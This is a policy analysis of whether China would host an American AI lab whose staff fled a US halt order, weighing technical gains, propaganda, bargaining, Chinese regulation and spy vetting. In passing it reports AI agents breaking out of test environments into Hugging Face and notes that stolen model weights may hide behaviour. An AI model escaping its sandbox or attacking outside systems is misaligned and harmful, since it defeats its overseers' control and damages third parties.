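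The thirty-to-one figure therefore leaves out almost all returnees, who are the people most likely to bring an American lab's knowledge to China. The evidence on how many researchers return is mixed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for China. An analysis by *The Economist*, cited in *The Business Times*, suggests faster change: among Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

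Some of those who return are very senior. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in 2025. Tencent hired its chief AI scientist from OpenAI, and in January 2026 Alibaba recruited a former head of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. China already has people who know how American frontier labs worked a year or two ago. The sixty would bring more recent knowledge and would be used to working together, but their hosts would already know some of what they had to offer.

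A halt would probably also bring China many more returnees. By the Carnegie study's percentages, about 4,500 of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China work outside the country. If an American halt persuaded 2% of them to go home, China would gain about 90 researchers without sheltering anyone. Few would come from the leading labs, but they would be Chinese citizens, and their return would cause no diplomatic trouble. If we roughly assume that a third of what the sixty know would have reached China through these returnees, the gain in version A falls from 2.7 months to 1.8. The gain in version B falls only from 6.6 months to 6.2, because returning researchers can't replace the weights.

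### How the value falls with time

Under a unilateral halt, the defecting lab's best model stops improving while Chinese developers carry on, so its lead shrinks every month. The estimates above assume that the newcomers arrive as soon as the halt begins. If they arrived three months later, with the original inputs, the remaining lead would be four months. The gain would drop from 2.7 months to 1.2 in version A and from 6.6 to 3.9 in version B. All of the remaining gain in version A would come from faster research later on. After six months, even the weights would add nothing, because Chinese developers would match the model in the month it took to get it running.

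The decline might be slower than this. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting second place and copying the leader cheaply. A follower gets less help once the leader stops releasing anything, so Chinese developers might take longer than seven months to catch up. They would then have to choose their own research directions for the first time. People who knew what the American lab had planned to try next would be useful at that point, so s might rise just as the transferred lead ran out.

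A joint halt would remove most of the time pressure on Beijing. If China's developers had really stopped, the gap would stay at seven months, and a secret programme would gain about as much from weights that arrived a year late as from weights that arrived on the first day. Under a unilateral halt, Beijing would have to decide within weeks to get most of the technical benefit. In version A, that benefit is small enough that political considerations could easily outweigh it.

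## What the host would gain in propaganda and bargaining

Chinese officials' and newspapers' responses to American calls to slow AI down give some idea of how Beijing would present a lab that fled a halt. In September 2026 Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China, and the Chinese replies mostly concerned that request.

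### Government statements and state media

The Foreign Ministry answered on 14 September. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he did not directly address the proposal to slow down. A day later he sounded milder, calling for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

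The Commerce Ministry's view of the essay is less certain. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that America wants technological hegemony, but the Korea Times links the ministry's remarks to a separate dispute, in which American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

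State media went much further. The state-owned newspaper China Daily called the executives' statements a "coordinated play". It alleged that they aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes a Beijing analyst who thinks the leading companies want to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

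The Chinese government can disown what state media publish. In July the Philippines complained about an offensive China Daily video, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that it was "not an act of the government" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026)). The editorials are therefore good evidence of what Chinese newspapers would print about a defecting lab, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership believes.

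### How an arriving lab would fit the story

China's easiest propaganda claim would be that talent chooses China. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, already argued that American immigration barriers and unpredictable research funding were driving elite researchers away while China reversed its brain drain. Very few American AI researchers work in China, so even a handful of Americans among the sixty would attract attention.

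A unilateral halt would be harder to present as containment, because it would leave Chinese labs free to continue. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it keeps running. An actual halt would prove him wrong. But the same article treats both the call to slow down and the opposing call for no moratorium as attempts to contain China, so the newspaper could probably describe a halt the same way. It might say that Washington had stopped its own labs only to demand that China stop too.

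Defectors who said publicly that their government had exaggerated the danger would be especially useful. Some might sincerely believe it, but people who face prison at home and depend on Beijing for their residence permits are not very convincing witnesses.

The newcomers would also come from companies that many people in Chinese AI distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the best AI to be open and cheap and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. If the newcomers published their work, they would fit China's image as the home of open AI. In version B, China could also publish the weights. This would be a dramatic gesture, but it would give everyone the technical gain and prove that China had the weights.

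This publicity requires hosting the lab openly, which could backfire by ending the halt. If the sight of American researchers in Beijing persuaded Congress to lift the halt three months early, China would lose about three months of catching up, more than the 2.7 months it gains in version A. In version B, the halt would have to end about seven months early to cancel the gain. The comparison is crude, but the risk gives Beijing a reason to keep quiet about the lab even if Washington never retaliates.

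### What sheltering a lab would contradict

The most authoritative Chinese statement on AI is evidence against China sheltering a lab that defies a halt order. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said governments should ensure AI is "always under human control". He asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for constant improvement of measures to prevent loss of control. He also called China a "responsible major country" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years.

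China has put diplomatic effort into this image. The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. An observer at the conference, quoted in Fortune (2026), read the speech as a signal to the developing world that China is a reliable partner. China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said after Xi's visit in September that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). China would find it hard to reconcile that position with sheltering people who had just fled another country's halt order.

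The contradiction would be sharpest if Washington had ordered the halt out of fear of AI that improves itself. Chinese authorities share that fear, at least in published documents. On the same day that Guo complained of fearmongering, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework warning that AI already shows a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and might exceed human control (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the concern to a 2024 framework, which could not rule out that future AI would copy itself and seek power.

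In April the White House accused China of stealing from American AI labs on an industrial scale, and Guo replied that there was no evidence for this (Zhou (2026), in *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). Version B would create a second problem, because that denial would be very hard to maintain if the weights of a leading American model turned up in a Chinese data centre.

Beijing could probably explain most of this away. In the same speech Xi objected to "overstretching" national security, and officials could say that the halt did that. They could add that the newcomers would be safer under Chinese supervision than on the run. Countries that joined the new organisation to get training and technology might not care much about sixty researchers.

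The governments most likely to care are those that might negotiate AI safety agreements with China, so the damage depends on how much Beijing wants such agreements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that since 2023 China has supported United Nations talks on an international institution for AI, though supporting talks requires little of it. Beijing also has a security reason to want the lab's technology. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could find and exploit weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. A government that believes this would want to study such a model closely.

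### What happened to Edward Snowden

In 2013 China had to decide what to do with Edward Snowden, an American fugitive who was embarrassing Washington. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had flown to Hong Kong in May with a large collection of secret files and given them to journalists. The first articles appeared on 5 June, and he revealed his identity four days later. He then told the South China Morning Post that the NSA had hacked computers in Hong Kong and mainland China.

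The timing was excellent for Beijing because President Obama had met Xi in California that week and pressed him about Chinese hacking of American companies. Chinese officials could reply that the Americans did it too. The state news agency Xinhua called the United States the biggest villain of the age.

American prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and espionage offences and asked Hong Kong to arrest him. Unlike mainland China, Hong Kong had an extradition agreement with the United States. But on 23 June, two weeks after he revealed his identity, Hong Kong let him fly to Moscow. Its government said the American paperwork did not fully meet local legal requirements, and asked Washington to explain the reported hacking. Albert Ho, a Hong Kong politician and one of Snowden's lawyers, said an intermediary had urged Snowden to leave. Ho said he believed the intermediary was acting for Beijing,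 but Beijing never confirmed this.

China got most of the benefit of Edward Snowden's leaks without keeping him, because the revelations were already public. Letting him leave also spared Beijing a long extradition case, which would have forced it either to hand over a popular figure or to block the request openly. This angered the White House, which called his release a deliberate choice that would damage relations.

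Snowden ended up in Russia partly by accident. Washington had revoked his passport, and he spent more than five weeks in the transit area of a Moscow airport. President Putin said that he could stay if he stopped harming the United States, and on 1 August Russia granted him asylum for a year. He became a Russian citizen in 2022. Russia's motives are partly guesswork, but it had no extradition treaty with the United States, relations were already poor, and returning him under pressure would have looked weak. Russia gained a famous critic of American surveillance and a reputation for not giving such people up. Whether its intelligence services learned anything from him is disputed, and Snowden says he took no documents to Russia. The most visible downside was that Obama cancelled a planned summit in Moscow, though the White House also cited disagreements over arms control and other matters.

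The Snowden case suggests that a host gets the propaganda benefit quickly. Beijing had what it wanted within about two weeks, and it found a legal technicality that let it avoid both handing Snowden over and protecting him. If a defecting lab offered China only a chance to embarrass Washington, China would again have good reason to let the lab's members move on to another country.

Beijing would have more reason to keep a working lab than it had to keep Snowden, because the lab's technical value would depend on its staying. Snowden's documents could be damaging wherever he lived, but the sixty newcomers would need months and a data centre to be useful. They would also win less sympathy abroad. Snowden exposed surveillance that angered people in many countries, including American allies, while the lab would be defying an order that its government had presented as a safety measure.

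### What the people would be worth in a trade

Washington would want the defectors back to stop their work, punish them and discourage others. Beijing would want better access to chips, lower tariffs or both. It already connects chips with cooperation on safety. Lizzi Lee, whom The Korea Times also quotes, says the obvious question for Beijing is what such cooperation looks like while America restricts its access to computing power. Chinese negotiators could present the lab's return as a contribution to AI safety and ask for chips in exchange.

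Past exchanges suggest the host would win smaller concessions. In December 2018 China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, days after Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. All three were free to go home on the same day in September 2021. China denied any connection, but few outsiders believed it. The apparent trade took almost three years and exchanged people for people. Trading chips or tariff relief for fugitives would be much more unusual, and an American president who agreed to it would be accused of paying a ransom.

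Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens, so Beijing could legally offer to return only the foreigners among the sixty. China also has no extradition treaty with the United States, so returning anyone would be a political decision that Beijing could time as it liked.

The bargaining value would fall with time. In the first few weeks, before the newcomers had taught their hosts much, Washington could still prevent most of the transfer by getting them back. After six months of questioning, getting them back would not undo the transfer. In version B, Washington could never be sure that China had deleted the weights, so even an early deal would be worth less than it seemed.

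Trading the defectors away would also deter later ones. A researcher considering a move to China would see that Beijing's protection lasted only until Washington made a good enough offer. Chinese citizens returning home would worry less because they would run little risk of being sent back, but foreigners would probably stop coming. Russia has avoided this problem by keeping Snowden for 13 years.

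How much that matters depends on whether Beijing expects more defectors. Early in a halt, it might hope for several more teams, so trading the lab back quickly would be a mistake. Once Chinese developers had caught up, later defectors would have less to offer, and looking unreliable would do Beijing less harm. But Washington would then have less reason to make concessions to get the lab back. Beijing could therefore probably get the most for the lab when it has the most reason to keep it, which makes a large trade for chips or tariff concessions unlikely. It might more easily hand over a few people who had turned out to be of little use, as a small part of a wider agreement.

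## Which Chinese rules an arriving lab would fall under

If Beijing kept the sixty newcomers instead of trading them, they would fall under laws that weren't written for foreign defectors. Those laws make it fairly easy to start AI research in China but much harder to leave with anything valuable.

### Permission to live and work there

A foreign-owned company may face limits on what it can do in China. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) found no licence requirement or foreign ownership limit for generative AI services as such. Limits apply when a company uses AI in a sector that already has them, such as telecommunications services or online video. Beijing revises its list of restricted sectors from time to time, so the position may have changed since the note was published in July 2023.

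These limits would hardly matter if the lab were quietly absorbed, because its staff would join an existing Chinese company or institute as employees. The limits would matter more if the lab wanted to remain a separate organisation under its own leaders.

The lab's people would also need a right to stay in China. Song and Guan (2026), also of Han Kun, explain that China does not recognise dual nationality and that Chinese citizens who settle abroad and acquire another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one. A researcher who grew up in Wuhan and became an American citizen would therefore arrive as a foreigner. Foreigners generally need a visa or visa-free entry that matches what they do in China, and they may also need work and residence permits for a long stay. Authorities can ban anyone who lies on a visa application from entering for one to five years. A government that wanted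 the sixty people could issue their permits in a day, but without its help most of the foreigners among them could not lawfully work.

### The 2023 rules on public AI services

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop and use the technology without offering it to the public there. This exemption appears in both the Chinese original and the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Duan and colleagues explain that regulators added it after public comments on an earlier draft.

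Sixty researchers training a new model without releasing it would therefore have nothing to register under the Interim Measures, which also do not limit the size of a training run. The Chinese government would not need to make an exception for the work that the American halt order forbids.

The burden begins when a developer launches a public product. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The earlier draft would have required the assessment from every provider, according to the Library of Congress (2023). According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, developers ask the model thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power", and it must give the approved answer at least 90% of the time. They screen the training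 data in a similar way. When the rules were new, some companies waited several months for approval.

Under Article 19, a provider must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Researchers who left America to escape government supervision might dislike this, but a Chinese sponsor could launch the product under its own name and deal with the inspectors itself.

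Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources and to respect other people's intellectual property. On a plain reading, the stolen weights in version B of the running case would fail both requirements. But the article binds only providers of public services, so a host could stay within the Interim Measures by keeping the model for its own researchers. It would probably want to do that anyway to hide the theft.

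### Safety guidance and standards

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, warns of AI improving itself beyond human control. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The committee published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

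The framework is almost certainly guidance and not law. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said it sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) calls it an outline of principles. Ignoring it would probably not break the law, but would give officials a reason to distrust the lab.

The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A policy from May already directs developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they broke into Hugging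 Face, a website where developers share AI models. Chinese regulators would therefore have good reason to ask what an arriving lab's own model had done in testing.

China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic wants. On paper, then, a defecting lab might have fewer outsiders watching its daily research in China than under strict American rules that stopped short of a halt.

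### How data could tie a model to China

Chinese law sorts sensitive data into grades, and the two relevant here are important data and core data. Important data is, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Core data is more sensitive.

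On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would extend these grades to models. Developers would need a licence to export a model trained on important data and offered as a service, and they could not export one trained on core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, points out that these restrictions could apply even if the data never left the country.

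If the host let the newcomers continue training the version B model on records from China's power grid, and the state classed those records as important data, the improved model would need a licence to leave. The draft exempts a model if the important data is lawfully available to the public. It also exempts a model if important data makes up at most 0.1% of the training data, that data hasn't substantially improved core research in its field, the developer takes safety precautions and the model doesn't reproduce the data. An exempt model might still need a licence on other grounds.

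### The draft export controls

The October draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The bans mostly cover narrow uses, such as software that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure.

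The licence requirement for large models would matter most to a defecting lab. It covers what Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the core technologies of a model, including its weights, source code and architecture. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- developers trained it with at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights
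- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Both law firms treat training on important data as a separate ground for control, though The Straits Times' report reads as if a large model would be controlled only if it had also been trained on such data.

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) reports that by 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the computing test, and the largest had used about a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and lets a model qualify on performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. In the running case, the lab's best model would easily meet this test, since it is seven months ahead of anything in China.

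The Commerce Ministry told Xinhua that the key question under Chinese export law is whether restricted technology moves out of China. On that reading, American weights could become a controlled Chinese export once they were in a Chinese data centre. If the lab fell out with its hosts, it would then need a licence to take the model to a third country. Beijing might even cite the rule to refuse if Washington asked for the weights back.

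The draft affects Version A less directly because people don't count as technology under it, but what they built in China would. The draft also covers methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips and keeping them running together when parts fail, if those methods meet certain performance thresholds. The sixty would be teaching their hosts this kind of knowledge.

Under the draft, foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app or over the internet, because the model would stay in China. Running it on computers abroad would count as an export, but a company that used its own cloud there could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue almost immediately. Publishing AI technology as open source would also qualify for an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain would need no licence. A defecting lab could therefore sell its services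 abroad, and perhaps publish its work, but it would need permission to move its unpublished technology out of China.

The catalogue had probably not changed by early December. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. But one part has been binding since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer any listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of it. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by that date, and the ministry can add cases by announcement. Officials learn from registration what is about to leave, but registration is not a licence and doesn't by itself let them refuse. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the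 catalogue that came with such a duty.

The ministry presents all this as routine maintenance that keeps AI under human control and is aimed at no particular country. Its record suggests another purpose as well. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale. It could use the new entries to gain a similar say over a defecting lab.

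### Who may leave the country

Rules about people could restrict an arriving lab more than rules about technology. A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the Commerce Ministry and other central authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) summarises the regulation's 19 articles.

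Song and Guan note that officials may not stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer, and must normally explain the decision in writing and say how to challenge it. But officials can skip the explanation in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation, either of which might apply to a secret AI project. The regulation also sets no fixed term for this kind of ban, while bans for passport fraud or for crimes abroad against China's interests last from six months to three years.

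In the running case, this power would apply only to those of the sixty who were still Chinese citizens and had broken Chinese rules. Breaking the American halt order would not count. An older law gives the state a much broader power over citizens. It can stop them from leaving whenever the authorities decide that their departure may harm national security or interests. The same law lets the state stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case or, if a court so decides, parties to an unfinished civil case. The Counter-Espionage Law adds further powers.

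The Chinese government also reportedly imposes restrictions that it has not published. The Decoder, summarising a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, writes that people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official permission to travel abroad. In March 2025 the authorities had reportedly only advised AI executives to avoid the United States. The report doesn't make clear whether foreign employees also need permission, but a government that restricts its own researchers would be unlikely to give defectors more freedom. If the report is right, the sixty would probably need permission as soon as they joined a leading Chinese company.

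### What happened to Manus

The Manus case is the best evidence of how Beijing treats an AI company it considers its own. Manus, which develops AI agents, started in China and then moved to Singapore with forty technical staff, whose departure annoyed regulators. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry examined the sale, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, led a security review.

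In March 2026 the NDRC summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, although both were based in Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Beijing then blocked the sale. ChinaTalk describes the deal as reversed, but it is less clear how fully the two companies have separated or whether the founders can travel again.

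Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore, because its founders went to China when officials summoned them. A lab that defected to China would be even easier to control, since all its people and computers would already be there.

Beijing also made the Manus decision before it had a rule written for the purpose, relying on its powers over investment. The October draft, which came months later, would treat handing a foreign owner control of restricted technology in China as an export control matter. According to ChinaTalk, this effectively turns the Manus decision into a general rule, and moving a company's legal home abroad would no longer help it escape. Today's Chinese law is therefore only a partial guide to what might happen to a lab that moved there.

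The comparison with Manus is limited because Manus was a Chinese success that Beijing didn't want to lose to an American buyer, while the lab in the running case would be American and would have come to China by choice. Beijing might feel less entitled to keep it, and might fear the bad publicity of detaining foreigners. But Americans whom China prevented from leaving would normally ask the US embassy for help, and embassy staff would want to bring the lab's staff home to stand trial.

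### How tightly the state might hold a powerful model

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July, estimates what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at breaking into computers had alarmed the White House. It describes three outcomes for a scenario involving a hypothetical future model from Z.ai.

In the first outcome, Z.ai publishes the weights as usual, and the state tightens its checks only on later models. In the second, government ministries and large state companies get access first and use the model to repair their own systems. Trusted private companies get access months later, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. ChinaTalk calls this "Glasswing with Chinese characteristics", after the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. In the third, the state keeps the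 full model for itself, uses it to attack foreign computer systems and gives the public only a weakened version. Researchers on the government side also have to hand in their passports.

The authors, whom the article identifies by first name, disagree about which is most likely:

| Author | Published freely | Staged access | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
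| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan argues that publishing a powerful model benefits many people a little, while the harm falls on security agencies that hate the idea of giving everyone hacking tools. But he thinks Xi has learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state is bad at producing breakthroughs itself. Aqib was impressed that Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 without any visible official scrutiny. Lily expects the Party's hopes for productivity to prevent a permanent lockdown. Irene notes that China has run secret strategic projects before, such as its early nuclear weapons programme, and argues that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory.

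These estimates are informed guesses by four colleagues who follow Chinese AI closely, and they aren't independent, because the four debate with each other. They also predate the October draft, which offers automatic licences for open source and so gives little support to the idea of a general lockdown. Still, on average the four put the probability of some restriction of access at about two-thirds.

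The 22.5% estimate for the third outcome is probably much too low for version B. It was made for a Chinese model that its makers would want to publish for profit or prestige, and a stolen American model would be more embarrassing to release and possibly more powerful. Irene also notes that China has few star researchers, that many have lived abroad, and that Beijing would be wary of putting them on secret projects but might have no alternative. Beijing would be even warier of using the sixty.

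### Deterrence and waivers

Researchers who had defied a government because they wanted freedom would have good reason to dislike these rules. They might need permission to travel, they could not take their technology elsewhere without a licence, and any product for the Chinese public would have to pass political tests. In version B, the state might also take over their model. Some would probably rather stop working on frontier AI than accept this.

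But the alternatives may be worse for the lab's staff. They might face prison at home, and few other countries could offer enough chips. If they are in a hurry to resume their work, they may also pay little attention to rules that only become a problem when they try to leave.

Beijing might instead waive any rules that got in the way of a project it wanted. Sheehan describes Chinese AI regulation as deliberately flexible, with many details left to technical standards that companies help shape. Regulators meet developers often and can adjust their demands. The automatic licences in the October draft give officials another way to help a favoured project. Nobody has documented Beijing exempting a foreign AI team from its rules, so this is an inference from how the system works. Beijing might not need to waive much, because the Interim Measures already exempt private research.

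Waivers would help the lab most at the beginning, when both sides wanted the work to start. But an official who overlooked a missing permit then could still enforce the rule later, so the lab's staff would find it hard to rely on any promise about leaving. The Manus founders' experience suggests that the authorities would find a legal basis for stopping them if they needed one.

Chinese law should therefore barely lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that Beijing would agree to shelter the lab. It has more influence on the form shelter would take. A team inside an existing Chinese company would need fewer permits than a separate foreign lab, which makes quiet absorption more likely than open hosting. The law also affects who would be willing to stay. Chinese citizens who planned to return home for good would give up relatively little, while foreigners with families abroad would risk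 the most.

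## Whether the security services would trust the newcomers

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service, would want to question the sixty newcomers before any Chinese developer put them to work. Its officers would care more about whether one of them still worked for Washington than about what they knew. This is a guess, because the only evidence is what Chinese officials have said and done about American technology and what happened to a few Cold War defectors.

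### Why the offer would look suspicious

The officers would be looking for a dangle, or false defector. Dangles can steal secrets or spread disinformation. According to Orleans, in *Beautiful in Another Context*, the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent an officer named Aleksandr Zhomov to the CIA in the 1980s as part of a disinformation campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer secretly working for Moscow.

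An American agent inside a Chinese AI project could report how many chips it had and how fast its models were improving. He could also slow the project down with bad advice. Chinese engineers could try a training method he said worked, but if he said a method had failed, they would have to use scarce computing time to check, and saving that time is much of the reason for wanting him.

A public quarrel with Washington would give an American agent good cover, because it explains why he left and journalists can confirm it. The halt order would almost certainly be genuine, since no government would close its most valuable research programme to plant a spy. But an American intelligence service could exploit a genuine order by asking one employee to join colleagues who were leaving anyway. Several American labs also work for the Pentagon, so some of the sixty might have had ordinary dealings with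 officials that would sound bad in an interrogation.

Chinese officers would also ask how the group got out. Washington has strong powers to stop a departing lab, so they might suspect that someone let this one go. Suppose an officer believes that 2% of such attempts are staged, that staged attempts always succeed, and that genuine ones succeed 10% of the time. Of every 1,000 attempts, 20 staged ones and 98 genuine ones would reach China, so about 17% of the groups that arrived would be staged. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an officer who thinks American controls are strong should be wary of anyone who gets past them.

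In version B, the weights would count somewhat in the newcomers' favour. Intelligence services do give away real secrets to make a fake defector credible, but they choose secrets they can tolerate losing, and it is hard to imagine an American official handing China a leading model to place one agent. The security officers would still have to worry about the model itself, because a trained model may have hidden behaviour that inspection cannot rule out.

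### The chance that one of the sixty is an agent

A security officer could be almost certain that each newcomer was honest and still see a substantial chance that the group contained an agent. If each of sixty people independently has a 0.5% chance of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or 26%.

If vetting catches 70% of agents and wrongly rejects 5% of innocent people, the chance that any given newcomer is an agent who passes falls to 0.15%, and the chance that at least one agent gets through falls to about 9%. The host would also turn away about three innocent researchers. Because agents are so rare, vetting would reject about 14 innocent people for every agent it caught.

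The answer changes a lot with the first input:

| Chance that each newcomer is an agent | At least one agent among sixty | At least one agent after vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 9% |
| 2% | 70% | 30% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the Cold War shows they could be far off. Nearly all of the CIA's supposed Cuban and East German sources were working for the other side. They had offered themselves as spies, though, whereas most of a lab's staff joined it to do research. The formula also assumes the sixty are independent, but an American service might well place one good agent and stop there.

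The calculation leaves out researchers who become spies after they arrive, who may be the bigger danger. American officials could offer a homesick researcher a pardon in return for information, and screening him on arrival would not detect that.

Losing three people would do the host little harm, unless one of them was the only person who understood some stage of training. Three extra months of vetting would do much more harm if the weights also stayed unused. The effect would be the same as if the group had arrived three months late, which cuts the gain by more than half in version A and by about 40% in version B. Checking sixty foreigners properly could easily take that long, particularly when most of the records and former colleagues are in the United States.

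### What Chinese officials already suspect

China's Counter-Espionage Law gives the Ministry of State Security broad powers to act on its suspicions. A revision that took effect on 1 July 2023 widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to cover other documents and data related to national security and interests. Officers can inspect people's electronic devices, and organisations must help with investigations. The law doesn't define national interests precisely, so a newcomer who emailed an old colleague about a training run could be accused of espionage even if no one had told him the information was secret.

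The minister, Chen Yixin, published his warning about American models on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the internet regulator. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and says that security must be the baseline for developing it. His examples of threatening models were Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, which relays a *New York Times* report. The defecting lab in version B would bring a similar model.

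China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen also warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and that some Chinese users expose sensitive information by entering it into foreign AI products. He called for stronger security reviews and closer coordination between departments.

Some of this suspicion already concerns particular American labs. Dima (2026) reports in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* that China's industry ministry said in July it had found security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dima also mentions that Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its users' requests on to Claude, including Chinese military surveillance images. If that is true, employees of an American lab may have seen Chinese secrets before they applied for a visa, and the ministry would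 want to know who had seen what.

According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Chen sees AI's dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. That is to be expected from a minister of state security, and he was writing about hostile foreigners, not friendly ones. He also promised in the same article to promote technological exchanges. His views are good evidence that the ministry would investigate the sixty thoroughly, but weak evidence that it would try to keep them out.

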